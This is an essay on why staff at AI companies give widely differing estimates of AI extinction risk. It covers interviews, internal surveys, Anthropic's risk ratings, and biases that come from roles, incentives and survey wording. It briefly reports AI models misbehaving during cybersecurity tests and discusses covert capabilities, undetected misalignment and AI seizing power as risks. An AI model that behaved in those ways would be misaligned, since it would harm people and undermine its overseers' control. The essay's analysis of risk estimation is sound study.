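Some people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted the warnings. Some of them reacted with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it came with so little detail and evidence.

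Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. As reported, his argument is compatible with Hubinger's view, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance doesn't think it is inevitable either. To find out whether the two men disagree, an interviewer would have to ask Fraser how likely he thinks models are to pursue such goals.

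Rishub Jain worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company this year. He told the BBC that some of the mockery arises because the idea that AI might kill everyone is not new to people at AI companies. By his account, a colleague who laughs at the headlines may have had the same estimate for years, and that estimate may not be low.

Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes a harsher critic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He calls the extinction arguments science fiction and thinks they appeal to the laboratories because they help recruit a certain kind of person. If he is right about recruitment, capabilities researchers who joined because they found the stakes exciting would arrive with high estimates, as well as safety researchers. Coxon's account of his colleagues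 would then be accurate, but it would not be much evidence of danger.

Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking "your AC guy about climate change". People who train large models learn how fast the models are improving and how well their developers understand them, which both matter to the estimate, though they don't learn how a species dies out. Delangue's objection also counts against confident reassurance from people with similar jobs.

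None of these reported remarks includes a probability. The sceptics might put extinction at 1% or at 0.001%, a roughly thousandfold difference in odds, and they might have different time frames in mind. The BBC's interviews therefore show that some people inside the companies are doubtful, and Coxon's thread shows that some are afraid, but neither shows what share of staff holds either view.

### Interviews by Palisade Research

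Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can control advanced AI, has published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said it was at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

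The table sets these two estimates beside the main statements from September. A dash means that the reports give nothing for that column.

| Person | Position | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining, formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | Death of all humans | End of the decade | – |
| Hubinger | Alignment science, Anthropic | Death of all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
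| Christiano | Board of OpenAI | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |
| Irving | Formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | Extinction | – | About 50% |
| Nanda | DeepMind | Extinction | – | At least 10% |

Only Hubinger gave a numerical probability with a time period, and his figure is a bound rather than an estimate. Irving seems much more pessimistic, but he may have had a longer period in mind.

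Palisade says in its FAQ that the sample for its interview series is not representative. It approached people through its contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It has so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. It also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who helped build the company's information security programme and is now, according to Palisade Research, Palisade's executive director.

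A sample like this does little to constrain the average. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, of whom 5% put the risk at 50% and the rest put it at 0.5%. The mean is about 3% and the median is 0.5%, yet 100 people would be willing to say on camera that the risk is 50%. An interviewer with good contacts could fill twelve slots from that group several times over. Another interviewer, looking for sceptics, could choose from the other 1,900 and make an equally sincere series in which nobody is worried.

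The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of their numerical estimates. When Mary Phuong of DeepMind was asked about the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, she encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. Private interviews can reduce some of the pressure that comes from speaking publicly as an employee. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading laboratories. Almost none of them knew what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, and they expected mass job losses. Evidently, someone can work on a capabilities team and still give a high estimate of the risk. The researchers acknowledged the risks of AI and went on building it, many because they believe the benefits justify it.

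### Small surveys inside companies

In a staff survey, everyone answers the same question. Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI safety, ran one in April 2023 with wording close to that of AI Impacts, and received 23 answers from across its teams. The median estimate was about 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control, and about 80% for the same outcome from AI in general. The estimate for the broader risk is higher, as it should be when the same people answer both questions, whereas AI Impacts had given its versions to different people.

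Conjecture's medians are far above the 25% that leaders in AI safety gave in 2026. Its founders set up the company because they thought the danger was severe, and people who joined probably thought so too. The result shows that one employer's staff can differ widely from the rest of the profession, even from people in the same line of work. It is weak evidence about any gap between safety and capabilities staff at a large laboratory, and with 23 people, any breakdown by team would depend on a few individuals.

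In 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team rated how much they agreed with each item on a list of arguments that AI would by default lead to ruin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had published the list. The team members broadly accepted that a misaligned superintelligence could take over, but mostly rejected his claim that somebody must carry out a drastic "pivotal act" to stop everyone else from building one.

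This exercise produced no p(doom), but it showed where the raters disagreed. Two teams with estimates of 1% and 20% could rate the same list and first discuss the arguments on which their ratings differ most. The DeepMind ratings can't show how safety and capabilities teams would differ, because only alignment researchers took part. Bensinger's survey recorded respondents' employers, but it too included only people who worked on long-term risk.

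Anthropic has used staff surveys to help decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether better supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely or impossible, three thought it likely with powerful enough tools, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

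Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes, partly because several had given other answers that didn't fit well with that one. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. After these conversations, Anthropic reported in its system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

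The follow-up was sensible, since a vague threshold produces meaningless answers, but it covered only one side. If some of the eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the company intended, nobody would have found out, so the conversations could only lower the count. A fairer method would recontact everyone, or a random selection from both sides, with an interviewer who has no stake in the result. The same applies to a survey of extinction risk. If the head of a capabilities team queries only the estimates above 20%, or the head of a safety team only those below 1%, the group's figure will move towards that person's own view.

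### A "low" risk and a 10% risk at one company

Official ratings are a different kind of statement, and one of them seems to contradict Hubinger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Two weeks earlier Hubinger, the head of the company's alignment science team, had put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hardly anyone would call a 10% chance of extinction low, so either Anthropic and Hubinger disagree or they are talking about different things.

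The rating refers back to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, in which the company bases its argument on eight claims about its models. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The assessment centres on Mythos 5 and a system Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic later released Opus 5.5 and wrote in that model's card that its overall assessment "remains" the same. The assessment differs from Hubinger's estimate in the following ways.

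| | Anthropic's rating | Hubinger's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Claude Opus 5.5, on the basis of an assessment of earlier Anthropic models | AI from any developer, including systems nobody has built yet |
| Period | No end date attached to the rating | The next decade |
| Harm | Catastrophic harm | Death of all humans |
| Cause | Misalignment | Mainly superintelligence from recursive self-improvement |
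| Form | "Low" | Over 10% |

On harm, the rating is probably the broader of the two, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone. On systems it is much narrower, and that difference does most of the work. Let p be the probability that present systems cause extinction, and q the probability that later systems do so within the decade if present ones don't. The total is

p + (1 − p) × q

With p at 0.1% and q at 12%, the total is 12.1%. If p were ten times as high, the total would rise only to 12.9%. Hubinger has said he considers the risk from present models low, so nearly all of his estimate must come from q, which the rating for Opus 5.5 does not cover.

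A company could even rate every model it releases as low-risk and still agree with him. Suppose twenty generations of models appear over the decade, and each has a 0.53% chance of causing a catastrophe if none of the earlier ones has. Most people would call 0.53% low, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9947^20, or about 10%. Anthropic publishes such ratings often. It issued cards on 1 and 22 September, and *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the release of another model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

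So the two statements do not contradict each other, but this doesn't show that the company's assessors and Hubinger agree. The card gives no number for "low", so one reader could take it to mean 5% and another 0.01%. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose fiftyfold. To make their views comparable, the assessors and Hubinger would each have to give a probability for the same defined harm by the same date.

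Anthropic's and Hubinger's statements overlap most on the speed of AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, in which case a low rating for one model would be little reassurance about the next. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that the model remains far from substituting for its research staff, and that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Hubinger says recursive self-improvement is happening faster than the company had thought. These statements are compatible, because progress can be faster than expected and still fall short of a doubling. If those measures did show a sustained doubling within the next year or two, colleagues who had discounted this route to superintelligence would have a reason to raise their estimates,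 while a pace well below that for several years would give Hubinger a reason to lower his.

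## Why two teams in one company can give different figures

Two teams' estimates sometimes differ only because the teams answered different questions. If the estimates still differ once both teams answer the same question, management needs to know what the teams disagree about, which may be something other than how dangerous AI is.

### Agreeing about safety and disagreeing about speed

Suppose a safety team and a capabilities team both accept the median expert's figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a 2% risk of catastrophe if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The safety team thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. The capabilities team, which watches each training run improve on the last, gives it 80%. Each team's overall estimate is

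P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

| | Safety team | Capabilities team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 80% |
| Risk if progress is rapid | 10% | 10% |
| Risk if progress is slow | 2% | 2% |
| Overall estimate | 3.6% | 8.4% |

The teams agree about safety but disagree about how fast AI will progress. A manager who saw only the last row would miss this and think the capabilities team considered AI more than twice as dangerous. The teams' odds of rapid progress are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, a factor of 16, while their odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of only about 2.5. No argument about safety methods would close this gap, but if progress turned out to be rapid, both teams would move to 10% without having learned anything about safety.

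The company can detect this by asking each team for all three inputs as well as the total. The answers can also reveal disagreements between teams whose totals match. For example, a team that gave rapid progress an 80% chance, but put the risks at 4.25% and 1%, would report the same 3.6% total as the safety team, even though all three of its inputs were different.

Using only two scenarios is a simplification. In the institute's survey, slow progress leaves AI as a capable assistant, and rapid progress produces AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Many outcomes could fall between those two, and two people who expect "rapid" progress may still picture different futures. Adding scenarios adds terms to the sum and gives the teams more to disagree about.

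I made the capabilities team the more worried one in this example because neither the arithmetic nor the real cases rule that out. Jacob Coxon, for instance, worked on pretraining.

### Evidence that only one team has seen

Teams that agree about how fast AI will progress may still disagree about the danger because they have seen different things. Safety staff see safeguards fail, while capabilities staff see training runs stall and promising methods stop working, so capabilities staff know more about the engineering limits on what AI systems can do.

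Suppose both teams start with an estimate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The safety team then sees evidence that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, raising its odds to 3 to 19, or 13.6%. The capabilities team sees evidence that is three times as likely in a safe world, lowering its odds to 1 to 57, or 1.7%. If the two bodies of evidence are independent and the teams share them, the factors cancel and both teams return to 5%.

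Once two teams share their evidence, their joint estimate can fall outside the range of their original figures, so averaging those figures is a poor substitute for exchanging the evidence. For example, if each team had separately seen something alarming and arrived at 13.6%, sharing would raise both estimates to odds of 9 to 19, or 32%.

The best evidence that knowledge doesn't spread between groups is indirect. Most of the AI experts in Severin Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence. That is a published idea, and a laboratory's internal test results probably spread less easily. A company could easily check whether its teams share what they know by having each team list the ten observations that most affected its estimate, then asking the other team which of them it already knew. If each team already knew nearly all of the other's observations, unshared information can't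 explain much of the gap between their estimates.

### Different starting probabilities

People who have seen the same evidence can still disagree because they started from different probabilities, called priors. One researcher might reason from past technologies, none of which has destroyed humanity, and start at 1%. Another might reason from what happened to other species once humans became much more capable than those species, and start at 20%.

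Suppose both researchers learn of a result that each considers ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The first moves from 1% to 9% and the second from 20% to 71%. The gap between their estimates grows from 19 percentage points to 62, even though they agree about what the result means. The ratio between their odds is still about 25, so comparing only the percentages would give the false impression that the result had polarised them.

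One way to test for different priors is to ask both teams how much more likely a specified result would be in a dangerous world than in a safe one. If their answers are similar but their overall estimates differ, they probably started with different priors. If their answers differ, they disagree about how to interpret evidence, which they can discuss case by case.

Differing priors would help explain why AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave estimates from 5% to 95%, even though most of them presumably know the same arguments. But they may also weigh those arguments differently, so the range doesn't prove that their priors differ.

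### Choosing a team

Self-selection into jobs can produce a large gap even if nobody learns anything at work. Imagine 1,000 new researchers, of whom 200 put the risk at 30% and 800 put it at 2%. Half of the more worried group and one in twenty of the others join the safety team, and the rest join the capabilities team. The safety team then has 140 members with an average estimate of 22%, and the capabilities team has 860 with an average of 5.3%.

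If management averages the two team figures, it gets 13.7%. The average for the same 1,000 people before they chose their jobs was 7.6%. The extra six points come from giving 140 people as much weight as 860. The safety team deserves extra weight only if it has learned something, and a gap that comes entirely from self-selection is no evidence that it has.

Hiring can widen the gap between the two teams' estimates, because a safety team may prefer applicants who take the risk seriously. Asking new researchers for their estimates when they join and again later would show how much of the gap was there from the start.

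### The same case file read from two sides

A job may also change what a person believes. To separate this effect from self-selection, researchers have to assign roles at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) randomly assigned the roles in a lawsuit.

The lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describe an experiment in which one participant in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real case in Texas, and knew that the other had the same material. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read those pages had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000.

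After that they had half an hour to negotiate a settlement. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar to them, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't settle in time, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in this series of experiments predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. In the control group of the paper's own experiment, which used the same case, the average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783, or about 70% of the judge's actual award. Participants had no private information and had not chosen their sides, so neither private information nor self-selection could explain the gap.

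The 1995 experiment also varied when people learned their roles. Some knew their side before they opened the file. Others learned it only after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what would be fair. Negotiations failed more often when people had known their side from the start. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, take the 1995 result to show that the bias requires knowing one's role. On this account, the bias arises while people read the file, and someone who has already formed a view doesn't easily change it to fit a new role.

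Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. They again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller, so I trust the direction of the original result more than its size.

Before anyone runs a safety test, a company can ask its staff what each possible result would mean. They may still be influenced by the team they belong to, but they won't yet know which result they will want to explain away.

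### Whether people believe their own side

The players in the lawsuit had about $10 at stake in the negotiation and could earn only $1 for an accurate guess, so they may have convinced themselves of a view that helped them bargain. Engel and Glöckner removed that motive by assigning 149 students in Germany the role of intern for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The students outlined their side's argument, then predicted what a real court had decided. By then their role was over, and the only money left to earn was €5 for a correct prediction.

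Students who had worked for the prosecution still predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often, and put the probability of guilt 16 points higher. The students rated the evidence before and after taking on their roles, and the ratings showed that they mainly played down evidence against their own side. If the average estimates were near the middle of the scale, a 16-point difference about doubles the odds. An effect of that size would raise an estimate of 1% to about 2%, far short of 20%.

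Professional training may not do much to prevent role-induced bias. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students parts in a mock Supreme Court argument. Over 50% of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who argued for the other side. The students who played judges fell in between. In most semesters, students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. The gap was smaller in the one semester when they had known it for five days, so these data don't suggest that the bias keeps growing with time, although that class also had different reading material.

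Spamann also reminded a random half of the later classes that they were now giving an opinion as a "neutral, sober observer", but this had no detectable effect. Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier tried warning people about the bias, and that failed too. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

Making people write down the weaknesses of their own case did work. Babcock and colleagues tried this in 1997 with 49 pairs of business students. The average gap between their predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pairs, but the exercise takes only a few minutes, so two AI teams could try it. If their estimates move closer together after each team lists the best evidence against its own figure, one-sided reading was probably part of the reason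 for the gap.

These experiments can't show which side is biased. As Spamann points out, when two groups with randomly assigned roles make different predictions, at least one of them must be wrong, but the other could be exactly right. The same is true when a safety team estimates the risk at 20% and a capabilities team estimates it at 1%.

### Money and careers

Participants in the experiments held their roles for about an hour and had little at stake. Staff at an AI company may have years of salary and a large shareholding at stake. A capabilities researcher whose shares would lose most of their value if the company stopped training larger models has a reason to find the risk small. So does anyone who would otherwise have to conclude that their life's work is dangerous.

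Safety staff also have an interest in high estimates, which justify a larger team, more computing time and more attention from senior management. If the risk turned out to be 0.01%, many safety researchers would have given up other careers for a problem that hardly needed them. But they often hold the same shares as everyone else, which gives them a reason to estimate low. Capabilities staff can also have a reason to estimate high, because a technology that could end humanity makes their skills seem important. We can't tell the direction of someone's bias from their job title.

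The best evidence that paid professionals lean towards whoever hires them comes from accounting. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five difficult cases. Half were told to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. Years of experience made no difference. The clients were imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer, so real money might have a larger effect.

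A company could test whether money affects estimates by comparing people who do the same job but have very different amounts at stake. Researchers who joined just before a funding round may hold shares worth several times as much as the shares of those who joined just after it, for reasons that have little to do with their views on AI. If the early joiners give clearly lower estimates, money is a likely reason.

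### Loyalty to a project

People also grow attached to what they have built, even if they earn nothing extra when it succeeds. An engineer who has spent two years on a model may read a worrying test result as a fault in the test. A safety researcher who has spent as long on a monitoring system will tend to overestimate how much it catches, and so underestimate the remaining risk.

Loyalty can affect which comparisons a person finds relevant, as well as how they read a test. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides argued from what other districts paid, and each tended to pick districts that favoured its own case. The study was observational, and the negotiators may have chosen their examples as a tactic. Still, teams may be doing something similar when they compare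 AI with past technologies or with the rise of humans. If so, part of what looks like a difference in priors is due to loyalty.

A blind test could help show whether loyalty affects staff's estimates. The company could ask staff to rate the risk of several models, including its own and its competitors', from their safety results, with the models' names removed for half the staff. If people rate their own company's model as safer only when they know whose it is, the difference is due to loyalty. People in one company don't necessarily share the same loyalty, since engineers and managers at NASA also gave very different estimates of the same spacecraft's risk.

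### Figures people would rather not state

Two teams' figures can also differ because people don't always report the figure they believe. A capabilities researcher who thinks the risk is 15% may say 2% in a meeting about the next training run, and a safety researcher who thinks it is 1% may say 10% to avoid seeming complacent to colleagues.

The accounting research suggests that insincere figures are only part of the problem. In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues asked participants to value a company publicly while acting for a buyer or a seller. The participants then gave a private valuation, which only the experimenter saw, and were paid for its accuracy. The private valuations were biased in much the same way as the public ones, so the participants seem to have believed what they said. If AI staff are similar, anonymity will remove the figures people state only for show but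 not the biased ones they have come to believe.

The direct way to test whether people answer differently when named is to ask a random half of each team for named answers and the other half for anonymous ones. People in a small team may not trust a promise of anonymity, but a coin toss can hide their individual answers. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they put the risk at 10% or more. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 65% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The remaining 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the team really gives 10% or more. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise, and even with 100 people it could easily be off by ten points.

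### When a gap should close

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) presents a mathematical result about how long two people's disagreement can last. It starts from the idea of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

Aumann's agreement theorem assumes that two people have the same prior and update it correctly on their evidence. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

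Suppose a safety researcher and an engineer have the same prior, and it is common knowledge between them that her estimate is 20% and the engineer's is 1%. Her estimate must then be 20% for every piece of private evidence she could have that is consistent with their common knowledge. Averaging over those possibilities gives 20%, so that is the probability given the common knowledge alone. The same argument for the engineer gives 1%. But two people with the same prior can't get different probabilities from the same information, so their estimates can't differ if both are common knowledge.

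Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely. One sees a single toss land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees a different toss land tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Reconciling the two figures is harder if neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail also says 2/3, so the figure alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". That is true under Aumann's assumptions, though the two people may have to exchange revised figures several times before they agree.

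If two teams have exchanged figures and reasons at length and are still at 1% and 20%, at least one of the assumptions is false. The teams may have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information can't rationally have different priors. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against Harsanyi's argument, since people who respect each other's opinions do keep disagreeing, but he didn't consider this conclusive.

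Aumann's alternative explanation is that people suspect each other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant information. Even a mistaken suspicion is enough to keep their estimates apart. A capabilities team will discount the safety team's 20% if it thinks safety staff have a financial incentive to worry, and a safety team will discount the capabilities team's 1% if it thinks the engineers are protecting the value of their shares. Exchanging estimates also fails if the teams don't believe the stated figures are sincere, because their real estimates then never become common knowledge.

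Two teams can keep disagreeing even if everyone is honest and rational. If they disagree because they distrust each other, they can test that suspicion by predicting events whose outcomes will soon be known. If they started from different priors, exchanging more documents won't change the ratio between their odds, but strong enough evidence can still make the difference unimportant. Evidence that favoured safety by a factor of 1,000 would lower a 20% estimate to 0.025% and a 1% estimate to 0.001%.

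## How the wording and format of a question change the answer

Two teams with the same evidence and priors can report different figures if they fill in different forms. The company can easily fix this because it writes the forms. A change of format has moved people's answers by much more than the difference between 1% and 20%.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed educated members of the public about the chance of human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in "1 in X" odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The second figure is 750,000 times smaller, though those respondents had no new facts about extinction.

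People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those feel like the bottom of the scale, and 0.001% takes some effort to think of. Odds don't have an apparent lowest value in the same way. But the examples may also have lowered answers, since people who see a list of very rare events may assume that extinction belongs among them. FRI changed the format and the examples together, so its result can't separate the two effects. Neither median is obviously what the public really believes, and many respondents had probably never thought of a figure before FRI asked for one.

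In a comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an FRI employee, speaking personally, says the size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expects the effect to be smaller among the tournament's own forecasters, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. That is plausible, but it is one person's opinion. Many engineers are fluent with small numbers but have never settled on a probability of extinction. If a capabilities team answered on a form that listed hardware failure rates of one in a million, and a safety team answered in percentages, the forms alone could produce a gap between 1% and 20%.

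### Naming the ways it could happen

People tend to give an event a higher probability when the question spells out the ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Some students judged a broad category and others judged its parts.

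| Category | Judged as a whole | Parts judged separately | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other natural causes 33% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other unnatural causes 11% | 53% |

The estimates for the six specific causes add up to 126%, although each death has only one of these causes. Unpacking also didn't reliably improve the answers. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so unpacking brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and moved the estimate for unnatural causes further from it.

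Experience doesn't prevent the effect. Tversky and Koehler cite a study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people, including car mechanics, to estimate the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. On average, respondents gave a 22% probability to causes other than the battery, fuel system or engine. That rose to 44% when the form divided those other causes into specific ones, such as the starting system and the ignition system. The mechanics had worked on cars for 15 years on average and certainly knew that ignition systems can fail.

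Suppose a staff survey lists five routes to an AI catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a seizure of power by AI systems. A researcher who would have given 4% to "an AI catastrophe" might write 2% beside each route, which adds up to 10% if the routes can't happen together. The higher total may be the better one if the list reminded her of a route she had forgotten. But a list of reasons why things might go well, such as a slowdown in progress or better safety methods, could lower her estimate. A form that unpacks only the disasters is likely to give a higher figure than one that unpacks both sides. Unpacking may also help explain why AI Impacts got a higher median for its loss-of-control question than for its broader one.

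### How the form divides the possibilities

The number of answers listed on a form affects people's estimates even if none of the answers prompts a new thought. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) asked people to assign probabilities to a set of outcomes, and varied how the same possibilities were divided into outcomes. In five studies, people's answers leaned towards giving every listed outcome an equal probability. Fox and Clemen think people start from an even split and then don't adjust it enough. People who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes eliciting probabilities, showed some.

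A simple model makes the effect on a staff survey easier to see. If a form has n boxes, and a respondent gives weight w to the even split, the answer for one box is

w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × (the respondent's belief)

Suppose an engineer believes the chance of catastrophe is 2% and gives the even split a weight of 0.2. She would report the following estimates on three forms.

| Boxes on the form | Reported chance of catastrophe |
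|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 11.6% |
| Catastrophe and four milder outcomes | 5.6% |
| Three kinds of catastrophe and two milder outcomes | 13.6% |

The weight of 0.2 is invented, and real answers won't follow the formula exactly. But the formula shows why estimates of a rare event are so sensitive to the layout. The engineer's belief contributes only 1.6 points to each answer, and the boxes contribute the rest.

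The same form can also create a gap between teams that agree. If both teams believe the risk is 2%, but the better informed team gives the even split a weight of 0.05 and the less informed team gives it 0.3, they will report 4.4% and 16.4% on the form with two boxes, and the less informed team will look more worried.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined whether people who answer 50% in surveys mean the number or the phrase. They found too many 50s to take them all literally, and more of them when people had to come up with a figure themselves than when they marked a scale from 0% to 100%. In related work on a national survey of American teenagers, they and their colleagues found that the teenagers put their chance of dying within the next year at nearly 20% on average,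 when the true figure was below 0.1%. A surprising number of the teenagers had answered 50%.

When people with no view answer 50%, they distort a team's mean most if the event is unlikely, because 50% is so far from everyone else's answer. Suppose 14 people on a team of 20 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and the other six have no view but write 50%. The mean is 16.4%. If only one person on another team of 20 writes 50% for lack of a view and the rest say 2%, the mean is 4.4%. The first team would look almost four times as worried to management, although the teams differ only in how many people had no view. The median is 2% for both teams, but a median won't help if most of a team has no view.

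A box marked "I have no estimate" would have identified people who wrote 50% to mean "no idea". People such as Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who has no figure for extinction, could tick it. Some people who have a rough view may also tick it to save effort, so the company should report how many people did. The company can also ask anyone who writes 50% whether 40% or 60% would be clearly wrong. Someone who believes 50% may say yes or no, but someone who meant "no idea" will usually say that 10% would have been just as good an answer.

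### All tasks or all occupations

The AI Impacts surveys contain the largest known wording effect on forecasts of AI progress. AI Impacts asks about two milestones: high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Portfolio reports that in the survey fielded in 2024, the median year by which researchers thought machines had a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 2042. For all occupations, it was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later.

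The same conflict appeared in 2023, when the two questions gave answers of 2047 and 2116, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that, as in earlier rounds, some participants got one question and others got the other, so few people had a chance to notice the conflict.

Portfolio says the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and in how they asked the questions may contribute. One possible cause is unpacking, which means breaking a broad category into specific examples. Before answering about full automation, people who got the occupation version of the 2023 questionnaire estimated when several specific jobs would be automated and named one they expected to be among the last. People who have just thought about a surgeon or a novelist may find full automation harder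 to imagine than people who read the words "every task".

It is hard to say which date is closer to what researchers believe, and quoting only one hides the gap between them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the task dates far more widely than the occupation dates, and combines the two sets of answers into one forecast. Summaries can also confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 gap as evidence of framing effects, but describes the task milestone as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom used that definition in their older survey, and it is much easier to meet.

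Asking about tasks rather than occupations can change an estimate of risk. Suppose a researcher thinks AI could cause a catastrophe only after it can do all human work, and that the risk would then be 10%. If the survey asks about tasks and she gives the median answer, she thinks such AI is more than 50% likely by 2060, so her estimate of the risk by then is above 5%. If it asks about occupations and she again gives the median answer, her estimate is below 5%. A company could ask everyone both questions on the same page, so that people can see the conflict and resolve it themselves.

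### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even the answers to a clear question can mislead readers if whoever reports them misstates the question. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for reality.

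Asking respondents to predict a panel's vote gives the question a definite answer, because FRI can count the votes but nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". On average, respondents predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. FRI first reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.
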